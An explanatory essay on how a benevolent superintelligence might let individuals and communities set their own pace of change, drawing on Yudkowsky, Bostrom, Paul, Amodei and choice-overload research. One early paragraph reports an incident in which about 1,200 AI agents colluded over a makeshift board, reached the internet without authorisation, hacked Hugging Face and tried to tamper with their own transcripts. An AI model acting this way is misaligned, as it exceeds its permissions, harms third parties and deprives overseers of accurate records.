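# Letting each person choose their own pace of change under a superintelligence

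## A benevolent superintelligence and the question of pace

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human in every important field. No such system exists yet, but people who study the prospect expect that one could change human bodies, minds and societies within years. It might cure most diseases, reverse ageing, raise human intelligence, or move a person's mind from a brain to a computer (uploading). Most writing on the subject is about whether humanity could control such a system or survive it. A smaller literature, going back to the early 2000s, concerns what a superintelligence should do if it means well and knows how to act on that. The answer has to include how fast the changes should come, in what order, and who should decide. One proposal is to set no common pace and let each person or community take up changes when they wish.

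### Why assume benevolence

Assuming a well-meaning and competent superintelligence isolates the question of pace. The assumption is not a forecast, and today's AI systems give little reason to expect such a superintelligence. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that these systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misrepresent their work. In one incident they describe, OpenAI set roughly 1,200 internal AI agents to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorisation, hacked into the AI company Hugging Face for private information, and tried to tamper with the transcripts of their activity.

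Many people who expect superintelligence treat alignment, the task of making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend, as the only problem that matters, because they think an aligned AI will solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) disagree in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that fast progress would bring a series of hard-to-reverse decisions, for example over the rights of digital minds or the ownership of resources in space, and that some of these will come up before any aligned superintelligence is there to help.

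Pace is a somewhat different unresolved question, because it would remain even if a helpful superintelligence were already here. A competent adviser could forecast where each speed of change would lead, but that would not settle how much familiarity a person should give up for each extra year of life, or whose preference should win when neighbours disagree.

### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a fast pace by imagining the discoveries, inventions and political changes of 1925 to 2025 all happening in the ten years after 1925. The first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925, and people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. As the European empires dissolve, thirty new states write constitutions within a year. The Cuban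 Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

If everything had sped up equally, including thought and conversation, history would have run the same course in less time. Problems arise because some things do not speed up. People still need years to learn a trade or raise a child, and legislatures still meet on the same schedule. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer a second version of the thought experiment, in which technology advances at its historical rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They conclude only that human decisions would struggle to keep up with fast progress, not that fast progress would be worse than slow progress.

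They also think a century of technological progress will likely happen in less than a decade. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, but they estimate that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of humans. Once AI systems do about as much of this work as humans, the total will start to grow at roughly the AI rate.

Chan and colleagues examine a narrower question, how fast AI could improve AI. Better systems act as additional researchers, but discoveries get harder to find as the easy ones run out. The balance between these effects depends on r, which economists call the returns to research effort. Progress fades if r is below 1, holds steady if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Historical data from three subfields of AI suggest central values between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range after AI had taken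 over all AI research, and nothing else got in the way, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

The data behind those estimates are thin. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI systems of generally superhuman ability might not speed up technology very much, because experiments, new supply chains and regulation take time. A benevolent superintelligence would still face these delays. For example, a drug for ageing would still have to be tested in people as they age. The highest possible speed is therefore uncertain, but the question of pace would arise even at speeds well below a century of progress per decade.

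### What a benevolent AI might aim at

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early and influential account of what such an AI should aim at. In his opening example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without getting him what he wants. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together", and it should act only where those wishes agree. (Yudkowsky considered starting from each individual's wishes instead, but decided against it because he thought such a start would be impossible to undo.) Two of his aims bear directly on pace. The AI should leave options open and wait where humanity's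 course depends on choices that people have not yet made. It should also keep humankind in charge of its own destiny, with direct votes taking over once people have grown wise enough to cast them. Yudkowsky imagined CEV as a temporary arrangement that would give humanity "a breathing space to grow up".

Yudkowsky also guessed at what a good world under such an AI might be like, but kept this out of the core of the proposal because it was a guess. The AI would choose a small set of background rules rather than try to optimise each life in detail. These rules would be regularities like those in nature, not laws with penalties. One current rule is that people age, weaken and die, and he would like a better one. The rules should be few enough to learn in a reasonable time and clear enough that people can predict what will happen and plan around it.

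*Free to Optimize* (Yudkowsky, 2009) gives the reasoning behind this preference. People know that gravity makes no exceptions for individuals, so instead of praying for one, they learn how it works and build their aeroplanes accordingly. A powerful helper that watches over each life is different because it can adapt to individuals. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI predicts that a person, left alone, will earn $999,750. To make sure the person has at least $1,000,000, it hands over $250 and leaves. Yudkowsky asks how much of the million the person earned.

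If an AI predicts what each person will earn and tops up anything below $1,000,000 to that amount, a worker who earns $999,750 receives $250. On a simple count, 99.975% of the final sum comes from the worker. But if the worker had been idle, the AI would have predicted that too and given them the whole million. The final sum is either the person's earnings or $1,000,000, whichever is larger, so for anyone below the threshold an extra dollar of work doesn't change the total. If a second AI gives everybody a flat $1,000,000 instead, the same worker ends up with $1,999,750, and every extra dollar earned adds a dollar to the total. The second AI gives this worker four thousand times as much money as the first, yet takes away less of their control over how much they end up with.

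An obvious objection is that the $250 arrives first and the AI departs, so a person who then stops working really will be left with $250. Yudkowsky answers that the AI settled on $250 only because it had already predicted the person's effort. He accepts that this makes the value of help depend on how the helper reached its decision as well as on what it did. Someone who wants cancer cured has no reason to care who cures it or how, but people can reasonably want their own lives to follow from their own choices. A reader commenting on the essay suggested asking what the AI would have done if the person had worked more or less hard, which may be a cleaner test.

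That test matters for any claim that people are choosing their own pace. A superintelligence might want everyone to have given up ageing by 2060 and give each reluctant person exactly the encouragement needed. Each person would experience a series of free decisions, yet all of them would give up ageing on schedule. The choice is real only if the date would change when the person changed their mind.

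It is less clear whether background rules can be as simple as gravity. Another commenter objected that the rules people want concern complicated things, such as serious injury or unfairness, and that something intelligent would have to apply them, which brings back the watchful helper. One reply was that judges also reason in complicated ways, yet people can predict them by reasoning similarly. But this works because judges are human, and it works less well for a mind far above ours.

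### Reasons to limit speed

In the same group of essays, Yudkowsky asks how quickly people should improve, given the means. *Complex Novelty* (Yudkowsky, 2008) starts from a character in a Greg Egan novel who has altered his own mind to enjoy carving table legs and has made 162,329 of them. The last one taught him nothing new, and a mind that changes so little, Yudkowsky writes, "is scarcely experiencing time". He argues that people who keep learning will eventually need larger or better-organised minds to make sense of what they have learned, which sets a lower limit on how fast intelligence should grow. A later summary, *31 Laws of Fun* (Yudkowsky, 2009), adds an upper limit, which is that people should not get smarter faster than they can integrate the new intelligence. Yudkowsky also writes there that altering minds is more fraught than altering bodies or surroundings, and that small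 mental changes are preferable to big ones.

A separate reason is shock. In *Eutopia is Scary*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines Benjamin Franklin dropped into the early twenty-first century. Franklin would probably agree that life had improved, but he would still be amazed, disgusted and frightened. People today would react the same way to a good future if they landed in it "without slow adaptation", and some of the improvements themselves would horrify them. The essay on CEV gives a similar example, in which Americans of 1800 see the America of 2000. Yudkowsky thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

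Franklin's example favours gradual change, since later generations reached the same world over two centuries and find it ordinary. It gives less support to letting the most easily shocked people set the speed. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and in 1800 slow change harmed mostly enslaved people and protected the comfort of mostly free people. He also calls it a non sequitur to infer from shock that a change is good.

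Yudkowsky bases this argument on introspection, history and his own attempts to write fiction about good futures, not on measurements, and he gives no figure for the right rate of change. But if the limit is how fast a given mind can absorb change, there is no particular reason to expect the right rate to be the same for everyone.

### One pace or many

A superintelligence could hold everyone to a slow pace, move everyone at a fast one, or let people choose.

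Slowing change for everyone already has supporters in the debate over whether to build superintelligence. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. A slow pace would keep much of its appeal after superintelligence arrives. Courts, schools and families would have time to adjust, and people would still share roughly the same world. Yudkowsky's one piece of advice to humanity for that period was "Take it sloooow".

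But waiting could also mean deaths that a superintelligence would have prevented. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that 170,000 people die every day. At that rate, delaying a cure for ageing and disease by a year would lead to up to 62 million deaths. Bostrom asks when to launch superintelligence, given that the launch might kill everyone. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without it and 1,400 with it. An immediate launch then raises life expectancy if the chance x of universal death satisfies (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which means any x below about 97%. If the superintelligence is assumed to be benevolent and competent, x drops to nearly zero, but people still die each day it is delayed. The calculation deliberately considers only the interests of people now alive, a stance that Bostrom declined to defend as the correct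 one in an online discussion of the paper. It supports speed in medicine but gives much less reason to hurry changes to people's minds or their form of government.

Bostrom also observes that the best launch date differs from person to person. The old, the sick and the poor gain from an early launch, while people who are healthy and comfortable can wait. The launch can have only one date, so some people must lose out, but many of the changes that follow can reach different people at different times. A woman of eighty could take a rejuvenation treatment on the first day, while her neighbour of thirty could think it over for a decade. If both had to move at the same pace, a slow one might let her die and a fast one would rush him needlessly. At first sight, this favours letting individuals or whole communities set their own pace. The argument assumes that having the choice does people no harm,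 but Yudkowsky doubts that more options always help.

### What a pace consists of

"Fast" and "slow" are too coarse for most of these choices. The woman of eighty may want a new heart this week, no change to her mind ever, the household machines she already knows, and the village council run as it was when she was forty. Her pace varies by domain: body, mind, tools, institutions, and information, meaning what she is willing to learn about the world beyond her own.

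The order of changes also matters. Chan and colleagues give the example of AI speeding up the design of both viruses and vaccines. A virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient. A world that gets the viruses before the vaccines is worse off than one that gets both later. Order may also matter within a single life. For example, a person might do well to improve their judgement before deciding whether to remove their capacity for grief.

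Changes also differ in how easily people can reverse them. People can stop using a tool, but they can't choose to unlearn a piece of news, and a change to the mind may alter whether they want to change back. The harder a change is to reverse, the stronger the case for making it late, whatever pace suits a person's other changes.

Who chooses depends on the kind of change. A person can decide alone about their own heart, but a household has to decide together what to let into the house. No one can adopt a new court system alone, because a court works only if the other party must also appear.

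Even choices that people can make alone affect others. Economists use the word externality for an effect on people who did not agree to the choice. A family that heats its house with a wood stove, for example, sends smoke through the bedroom windows next door. Externalities can be welcome too, as when the same family plants a cherry tree that the whole street enjoys. Yudkowsky suspected that people's power to affect one another without permission is a deep part of human life and should not be given up lightly. He was not sure, though, and he allowed that a majority might want to rule out even the smallest such effect, a decision he did not think was his to make. The argument for letting each person choose a pace is easiest to make when the choice has little effect on others. The woman's new heart affects almost no one else, but if she takes up a much faster mind and goes back to work, it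 will affect her colleagues.

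## The case for letting each person choose, and the trouble with offers

The argument for letting people set their own pace needs four premises:

1. People differ in the pace that suits them.
2. Each person is a good enough judge of that pace.
3. One person's pace does no harm to others.
4. A person can refuse an offer at no cost.

If all four are true, a benevolent superintelligence can offer every change it knows how to make, impose none, and leave people better off than any single pace set for everyone would. The claim that nobody else comes to harm is probably the weakest, and it needs separate treatment. But the argument could fail even for a hermit whose choices affect nobody else, because the hermit might judge badly or suffer from the offers themselves.

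### Three people and one speed

Suppose, in an invented example, that three people would do best at paces of 1, 3 and 8, on a scale where 0 means no change at all. Each person's loss is the square of the distance between their best pace and the pace they live at. At a common pace of 4, the three people lose 9, 1 and 16, for a total of 26. No other common pace does better, because the total loss at a common pace c is 26 + 3(c − 4)². If each person picks their own best pace, they lose nothing.

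People do not have to judge perfectly for this to work. If all three miss their best pace by 2, they lose 4 each, or 12 in total, which is less than half the loss under the common pace. They would have to miss by almost 3 each before the common pace did as well.

However, a superintelligence that knew the three best paces could assign them, and the loss would again be zero. The differences between people are a reason for different paces, but by themselves they are not a reason to let people choose. The case for free choice also requires either that people know something about themselves that the superintelligence cannot find out, or that directing one's own life is worth some mistakes.

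People probably couldn't keep such knowledge from a system like the AI in Yudkowsky's example, which can predict a worker's earnings to the dollar. The value of directing one's own life is a better basis for letting people choose, and it is easy to include in the arithmetic. If having a pace assigned makes each person worse off by 5, choosing is better as long as people miss their best pace by less than about 2.2. If people mind being assigned a pace less than this, they have to judge their best pace more accurately for choosing to be better.

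### Options that hurt even when refused

In the simplest theory of rational choice, an extra option can't hurt. Someone who has X and hears about Y, which is worse, can just keep X. Yudkowsky's *Harmful Options* (2008) describes several ways this fails for people. Weighing options takes effort. People feel losses about 2 to 2.5 times as strongly as gains, so a diner who picks one dessert from a menu of fourteen may dwell on the thirteen they gave up. People also pick the worse option, sometimes because they misjudge it and sometimes because their willpower fails.

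A reader of the essay pointed out that an offer that looks better than it is can trap even a perfectly rational agent, so misjudgement is not unique to humans. An honest superintelligence would not make such offers. But honesty would not prevent the other harms, one of which directly concerns the pace of change.

Yudkowsky imagines a computer game with an always-visible side corridor that bypasses every enemy, leads straight to the goal and gives the player all the items and experience along the way. A player who refuses to use it still knows, with every alien they shoot, that there was an easier path, and Yudkowsky thinks this would make the game less fun. Some readers recognised the feeling, including one who finds *Skyrim* more satisfying at a hard setting but is tempted to lower the difficulty after every bad battle. Yudkowsky takes the idea further with a Devil who makes someone miserable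 by offering wishes, without ever granting one.

A woman who has spent twenty years learning the violin might feel the same way once an implant could give anyone her skill in a morning. Still, knowing that a shortcut exists doesn't spoil every pursuit. People run marathons on roads built for cars, and they play chess although computers have long been better at it. They do these things for their own sake. A biologist looking for a cure is in a different position, because patients need the cure. She could hardly go on searching for her own satisfaction while a superintelligence had the answer and would give it to anyone who asked.

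This kind of harm is also hard to remove by being tactful about offers, because the biologist would know that the superintelligence could do her job even if it never offered. To preserve her sense of purpose, it would have to refuse to help, reliably and in public, and patients would suffer as a result.

*Harmful Options* also mentions an experiment in which people who turned down a cookie did worse on later mental tests than people who ate one or never saw one. Yudkowsky cited it from memory, and psychologists have since had trouble reproducing results of that kind. The corridor example is better support for the claim that refusing an offer can leave a person worse off, because readers can check it against their own experience.

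### The Golden Oecumene and difficult locks

When Yudkowsky was young, he held the view he now criticises, that a benevolent superintelligence should go around "offering people lots of options, and doing as it was asked". He withdrew this in a companion essay, where he says he had believed it partly because it was easy to persuade others of it. People find the future less frightening if they imagine themselves in control of it, just as an acquaintance of his drives across the country because flying scares him, although flying is safer. He also admits that he avoided believing in paternalism because he was afraid of having to defend it in public.

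His example of where the old view leads is the Golden Oecumene, the society in John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. Superintelligent machines called Sophotechs give every adult enormous powers, and the first law permits any peaceful activity. When the hero, Phaethon, comes of age, his father warns him that an adult can delete his own memory or judgement in one foolish or angry moment, and that nobody may then cure him against his will.

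Yudkowsky mainly objects to the Sophotechs, who keep offering temptations to people who would be at much less risk if left to themselves. *31 Laws of Fun* describes the result as a world where people must go their whole lives without a single failure of willpower. Long lives make this harder. Suppose someone lives for 1,400 years, the life expectancy in Bostrom's model, and faces one ruinous temptation a year. If they refuse 999 times out of 1,000, the chance that they give in at least once is 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75%. This calculation pessimistically assumes that people never get better at refusing, but under a policy of constant offers they would have to become extremely good at it.

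Yudkowsky's alternative, in *31 Laws of Fun*, is that "dangerous options need correspondingly difficult locks". A person who wanted to stimulate their own pleasure centres could not get the operation on request, but could learn enough neuroscience to do it themselves. For more dangerous changes they would also have to do their own engineering, and for the most dangerous, their own science. He suggests that a single world authority might even be justified in banning standard textbooks in certain fields. The hope is that people who have learned enough to make a dangerous change will also know enough to decide against it.

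He distinguishes between stopping people from using a power they have grown into, which may be too much interference, and giving them the power before they are ready. Letting them buy it from one another falls somewhere in between. A superintelligence that only declines to give something away takes nothing from anyone, just as gravity, a background rule people already live with, does not oppress those who would like to float into space.

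The proposal is attractive, but it has several weaknesses:

- Skill is a poor sign of self-control. Anaesthetists understand opioids better than almost anyone, and some still become addicted to them.
- One person who opens a lock can show everybody else how. Keeping the lock difficult means controlling what people tell each other, which is a much bigger restriction than declining to make an offer. Yudkowsky's ban on textbooks is an early sign of this.
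- Greater intelligence opens every other lock. The change that many people would want first is therefore the one that would need the most difficult lock of all.
- Some of the people who would gain most from altering their minds could never manage it alone. Somebody with unbearable depression and no talent for neuroscience should not have to earn a cure.

Locks seem reasonable for pure bliss, where the danger is large and the benefit doubtful. They make much less sense for treatments. A superintelligence could lock bliss and give out treatments, but it would then be deciding which wishes count as medical needs, and people would disagree about many cases.

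### What experiments on choice have found

Psychologists have tested whether extra options harm people, mostly with food. The best-known experiments are by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper in 2000. In one, they set up a tasting table in an upscale grocery store with either 6 or 24 exotic jams. More shoppers stopped when there were 24, but 30% of those who saw the small selection bought a jam, compared with 3% of those who saw the large one. In another, people who chose a chocolate from 6 rated it 6.3 out of 7 on average, while people who chose from 30 rated theirs 5.5. As payment for taking part, 48% of the first group chose chocolates over money, compared with 12% of the second.

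Later attempts to repeat these experiments were less successful. One of the psychologists who reviewed the field repeated the jam study in a German supermarket and found no harm from the larger selection. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 50 experiments with a total of 5,036 participants. The average harm from a larger selection was 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 (a slight benefit) to 0.12. Published studies were more likely to report harm than unpublished ones, and older studies more likely than newer ones.

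An average of zero can result from effects that cancel out, and the individual results varied more than chance would explain. Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people who already knew what they wanted did better with more options. In one chocolate experiment by Alexander Chernev, going from 4 options to 16 had a harmful effect of 0.72 on people with no ideal in mind and a beneficial effect of 0.36 on people with an ideal. Each group had only about 45 people, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern appeared in other studies too.

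Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015) focused on these differences in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, an analysis of 99 results from 7,202 people. More choice was more likely to do harm when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they preferred, or they mainly wanted to choose with little effort. Once they took these conditions into account, they found a significant overall effect, unlike the earlier analysis. The two teams disagree less than this suggests, because both think that large selections are bad for some people in some situations, and both point to uncertainty about one's own preferences as part of the reason.

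That uncertainty would be common after a superintelligence arrives, because few people have a settled preference among ways of remodelling their memory. A competent adviser could make the decision much easier by cutting ten thousand options down to three, so the number of options doesn't look like a serious problem. But whoever picks the three has a good deal of influence over which one the person ends up with.

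Too few options may do more damage than too many. *Choice Deprivation, Choice Overload, and Satisfaction with Choices Across Six Nations* covers 7,436 people in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States, home to about half of humanity. People in most of these countries typically had less choice than they wanted in most areas of life, and only Americans commonly reported having too much. Having too little choice was also associated with greater dissatisfaction. The evidence for overload comes disproportionately from places where people already have a lot of choice, which may weaken the case for a superintelligence withholding options for people's own good.

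None of these experiments tests the Golden Oecumene. Participants chose among things such as jams, pens and wallpapers, and a wrong choice could not ruin anyone's life. The experiments measure the effect of the number of options, while Yudkowsky worries about a single option that is very tempting and impossible to undo. Addiction and gambling would be closer comparisons for that worry.

### Changes to the mind that does the choosing

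People are usually decent judges of a new tool or a new heart, because they can predict roughly what life with it will be like and will care about much the same things afterwards. With a change to the mind, they may be unable to predict what life will be like, and the change may alter what they care about. The philosopher L. A. Paul explains why in *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), the opening chapter of a book on experiences that change the person who has them.

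In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. The change is painless and permanent, and modern vampires drink only the blood of farm animals. All your friends have done it, and they say that they would never go back and that they can't explain to a human what it is like. The usual way to make a big decision is to imagine each outcome, judge how good it would be for you, and pick the best. Here you can't imagine being a vampire, so you can't judge how good it would be for you. Your friends' enthusiasm helps only a little, because it reflects the preferences they have as vampires.

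An experience can be new in this way without being important. Paul gives the example of a traveller choosing between pineapple and durian for breakfast, having never tasted durian. The traveller can't choose by which taste they prefer, but a wrong guess only means a breakfast they don't enjoy. In the serious cases, the experience also changes what a person cares about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* reserves the term "transformative experience" for experiences that do both. Paul's real-life examples are having a first child and, for someone who was born deaf and has built a life within the Deaf community, getting a cochlear implant.

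People facing such choices can still consult statistics about how others have fared, but she thinks it would be unsatisfying to settle your own future entirely by facts about people in general. She suggests deciding by whether you want to discover who you will become. Bykvist (2015), in a review also titled *Transformative Experience*, points out that this is demanding, because the discovery has to be worth something to you whether the experience turns out good or bad.

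Many philosophers think Paul exaggerates our ignorance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Elizabeth Harman argues that raising a much younger sibling gives some idea of what parenthood is like, and Amy Kind argues that a person with a good imagination can imagine it by building on their experience of babysitting. Paul replied to Harman that someone with enough similar experience has already had the transformation. Both objections are weakest for people who gain an entirely new sense, since nothing in their earlier life resembles it. The same is probably true for people who gain a much faster mind or become uploads.

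A superintelligence could help with part of this, a problem that the encyclopedia attributes to Sarah Moss. Even if half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, you cannot conclude that you have a 50% chance of finding it so, because you may belong to a smaller group with very different odds. A superintelligence would know which group you belong to and could reliably tell you, for example, that you have a 95% chance of being glad you changed.

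But predicting that a person will be glad of a change is not enough to settle whether they should make it. Sebo and Paul (2019), in *Effective altruism and transformative experience*, ask whether a rational decision should depend only on the preferences you have before the change, or also on those you will have after it. The man in Greg Egan's novel who rewired himself to love carving table legs was presumably very satisfied with the result. If a change acts directly on contentment, the person will be glad of it almost regardless of what else it does. The prediction should count for more when the change leaves a person's standards alone, as a new sense of hearing mostly does, and for less when it alters them.

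So people are not good judges of this kind of change, but that doesn't mean the superintelligence should decide for them. It would also have to choose between the preferences a person has before the change and the ones they would have after, and better forecasting can't settle that choice. If there is no right answer for the superintelligence to know, it loses its main advantage over the person, and leaving the decision with the person who has to live with it looks better than it did at first.

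### People who refuse help

Yudkowsky worries that people will accept too much, but Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries that some will accept too little. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay on the benefits of powerful AI, he calls this the opt-out problem and compares it to the anti-vaccine and Luddite movements. The people least able to make good decisions might refuse the technologies that would help them decide better. The gap between them and everyone else would then keep growing, and could create what he calls "a dystopian underclass".

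Whether the gap keeps growing depends on how the help works. To illustrate roughly, let p be the chance that a person accepts a useful aid to judgement, and suppose each accepted aid raises p by a fixed share s of its distance from 1. The average gain per offer is then s × p × (1 − p). Someone who starts at 0.9 gains 0.09s, and someone who starts at 0.3 gains 0.21s, so the second person catches up. Only a person who starts below 0.1 falls further behind at first, and even they catch up eventually. If instead every aid adds the same fixed amount to a person's judgement and better aids keep appearing, the person at 0.9 gains three times as much per offer as the person at 0.3, and the gap widens without end. Amodei's fear is justified if better judgement keeps bringing further gains of the same size, as it may well do while better aids keep appearing.

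Amodei does not think it ethical to coerce people. He would try to improve public understanding of science, perhaps with the help of AI. He suspects that the problem will fade, because opposition to new technology has historically been "more bark than bite". People complain but mostly adopt the technology, at least where each person decides alone. The technologies that opposition has held back, such as nuclear power, depended on collective decisions.

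That record is encouraging about vaccines and mobile phones, but people may not take to altering their minds as readily. Amodei's hope is also hard to reconcile with the proposal to let people choose their pace, because in his account the problem goes away when people stop refusing. Someone who thinks slow lives are legitimate would want to know which refusals are mistakes. Refusing a malaria vaccine because of a rumour is probably a mistake, but refusing to become twice as clever after hearing an honest description of it may not be.

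The two worries also conflict in practice. A lock that is hard to open protects people with poor judgement from dangerous changes, but if aids to judgement were locked too, the same people would struggle to get them. The obvious compromise is to make these aids very easy to get, especially ones a person can stop using, and to lock only changes that are hard to undo.

### Ways to slow a choice without forbidding it

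Most people who see a problem with unlimited offers would still prefer a mild remedy to a ban. Any remedy can be criticized as paternalism, which means restricting people's choices for their own good. A reader of *Harmful Options* asked whom people would trust to remove their choices, and whether that person would be justified even without their trust. One reply was that adults are very rarely justified in removing other adults' choices, but that parents can be justified in removing their children's, because they know far more than their children and care about them. Another reader found it "deeply creepy" to hear such arguments from someone who was planning to build a powerful AI.

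Yudkowsky thinks people distrust paternalism because of their experience with human governments, whose members are as foolish as everyone else and have worse incentives. A superintelligence assumed to be benevolent and competent would have neither fault, so this practical objection would not apply to it. Yudkowsky is sympathetic to the remaining objection, that a person's life should follow from their own choices. The remedies differ in how far they violate this principle.

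Under a waiting period, a person who asks for a dangerous change has to ask again a year later before getting it. In the earlier calculation, someone who gives in to one temptation in a thousand had about a 75% chance of ruin over 1,400 years. If they have to give in twice, and the second lapse is independent of the first, the chance drops to roughly 0.14%. The restriction is small, and anyone with a lasting wish still gets what they want. But lapses often aren't independent, since a person in a long depression may ask for the same thing every year. The objection that waiting periods are paternalistic is weak when the change can wait, but strong when the person asking is in pain or has less than a year to live.

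**Trial periods.** A temporary change of mind would give people the experience that Paul says they lack, much as a traveller who has never tasted durian can order a small piece. But the person who reports on the trial is the changed one. If the new vampire says "I'd never go back", the guarantor has to either respect this, which makes the trial permanent in practice, or change them back against their will. Perhaps the best version restores the original mind, keeps the memories, and lets the person decide then. This still forces someone out of a state they prefer, which is a more serious intrusion than making them wait, even if they agreed to return beforehand.

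**Binding oneself in advance.** People can ask the superintelligence not to offer them certain things, or to refuse if they ask for them later, much as the *Skyrim* player might want a difficulty setting that locks. This seems to escape the charge, since the restriction is the person's own. One participant in the discussion of *Harmful Options* hoped that people could at least trust themselves to limit their own options. The reply was that there would be no problem if people could always tell when to trust themselves. Someone who swears at twenty never to alter their mind may be making a mistake. If they want to be released at two hundred, the superintelligence will be enforcing the wishes of a person who in some sense no longer exists. A promise that expires after a few decades unless the person renews it would be easier to defend.

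One approach is for people to make reversible changes before irreversible ones, with the option to stop at any point. *31 Laws of Fun* similarly recommends looking for a change to the environment before considering a change to the mind. This is only mildly paternalistic because it restricts just the order of changes, although someone who has thought hard about a large change might resent years of preliminaries. A more serious doubt is whether small steps keep people in control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how love changes people gradually. No single smile, coffee or dinner transforms them, but after some decades they have become someone they could not have imagined. A series of small, well-informed upgrades could do the same. It would help if people stopped at set points to review all the changes so far and decide whether to continue.

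For most changes to the mind, combining a waiting period with reversible steps seems like a good policy. It guards against moments of weakness, asks little of people who know what they want, and leaves the final decision with them. But it doesn't address the problem of an offer that is always in view, and it makes delay somewhat more common, when Amodei would like less of it.

### When someone says nothing

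Many people would never get round to choosing. Scheibehenne and colleagues report that Iyengar and colleagues found American workers were less likely to join a company pension plan when their employer offered more plans. Choosing a pension is simple compared with choosing how to redesign one's body, so the default for people who don't choose is an important part of any such system.

There are three main designs. Under opt-in, nothing changes for a person until they ask. Under opt-out, changes arrive unless the person declines them. Under active choice, the superintelligence asks everyone and waits for a reply. In the three-person example, if nobody answers, everyone stays at 0 under opt-in, while under opt-out everyone moves at 8, the fastest pace any of them would want.

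| Arrangement | Best pace 1 | Best pace 3 | Best pace 8 | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses well | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opt-in, nobody answers | 1 | 9 | 64 | 74 |
| Opt-out, nobody answers | 49 | 25 | 0 | 74 |

The totals happen to be equal, but the person who would have liked to move fast loses out if silence is treated as staying put, and the slower two lose out if it is treated as agreeing to move. People who want to move fast are perhaps also more likely to speak up, since they want something they don't yet have, and this favours opt-in a little.

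A stronger reason for opt-in is that people left at 0 can still ask later, while a change to the mind may be permanent. For medicine, the same reasoning can favor treating people by default, because someone who never filled in the form could die of old age, which is irreversible. Doctors already treat unconscious patients in emergencies without waiting for consent, unless the patient has refused in advance, and few people object.

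Active choice removes the need to guess what silence means. It suits a decision such as whether to stop ageing, where both answers have large consequences and delay amounts to an answer. But it also forces everyone to consider the offer, including those who would have been happier without it, and requires them to answer the very questions that Paul thinks people have no good basis for answering. The superintelligence could soften this by accepting "ask me again in thirty years" as a reply.

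A superintelligence could also set each person's default to its best prediction of what they would choose. This would probably produce the smallest losses of any arrangement, but it comes very close to assigning everyone a pace, and a person who never objected might go through life without having decided anything. That hardly matters for a vaccine or a better roof, but it does matter for changes to the mind, where the opt-in design seems clearly best, with reminders for people who want them.

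Opt-in has another drawback, because asking for a change can send an unwanted message to other people. A reader of *Harmful Options* observed that some couples want a prenuptial agreement but would rather the law required it, because asking for one may anger the other partner. Similarly, a husband who asks to have his capacity for jealousy removed, or to become much cleverer than his wife, tells her something by asking, which he wouldn't have to do if the change came by default.

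## Archipelago designs, in which communities set a shared pace

Under the opt-in design, anyone who wants a slow life can simply not opt in. That is enough for someone who wants to keep their old heart, but it does much less for a man who wants to live without screens in a town where the doctor, the school and all his friends make arrangements through them. He wants to live on a street where people knock on the door, and he can't get that just by throwing out his own screens. An archipelago design might give him such a street. It consists of many self-governing communities, each with its own rules and pace, under a common authority that does little more than keep them from harming one another.

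### Why some paces need neighbours

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes being on a diet while colleagues kept leaving open boxes of free donuts in the doctors' lounge. He always took at least one. He could have asked his colleagues to stop, but they probably wouldn't have, and he would have encountered donuts elsewhere. He argues that telling people they are free to refuse doesn't make the problem go away, though he doesn't conclude that bringing donuts is wrong or that anyone should ban them.

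The man without screens has a further problem, because his way of life is worth little unless others share it. Suppose that in a town of 100 households, screens are worth 4 to each household whatever the neighbours do. Life without them is worth 0.1 for every household that lives that way, so it is worth 10 if all of them do. The first household to give up its screens gets 0.1 instead of 4 and will soon buy them back. Life without screens is worth as much as life with them only once 40 households have given them up. All 100 would prefer the town without screens, but if each decides separately, they may all keep their screens.

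A superintelligence could start such a town by collecting pledges and telling people to switch off their screens only when enough had signed. The town would be harder to keep going if newcomers cared less about quiet or if screens became more tempting each year, so residents would probably want rules about who may move in and what they may bring.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argues in *Let a thousand societies bloom* (2025) that limits on technology need what he calls immersion, as do good work habits and clean air. He says one person can't create the surroundings needed for this, and companies are under too much pressure to give customers what they already want. The economist Robin Hanson, replying in *Cultural Variety Is Crazy Hard To Fix*, adds that customs may need to change in bundles, because a custom that looks unattractive on its own may do well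 when others change with it. Going to bed at nine, for example, makes more sense in a town where nothing happens after dark.

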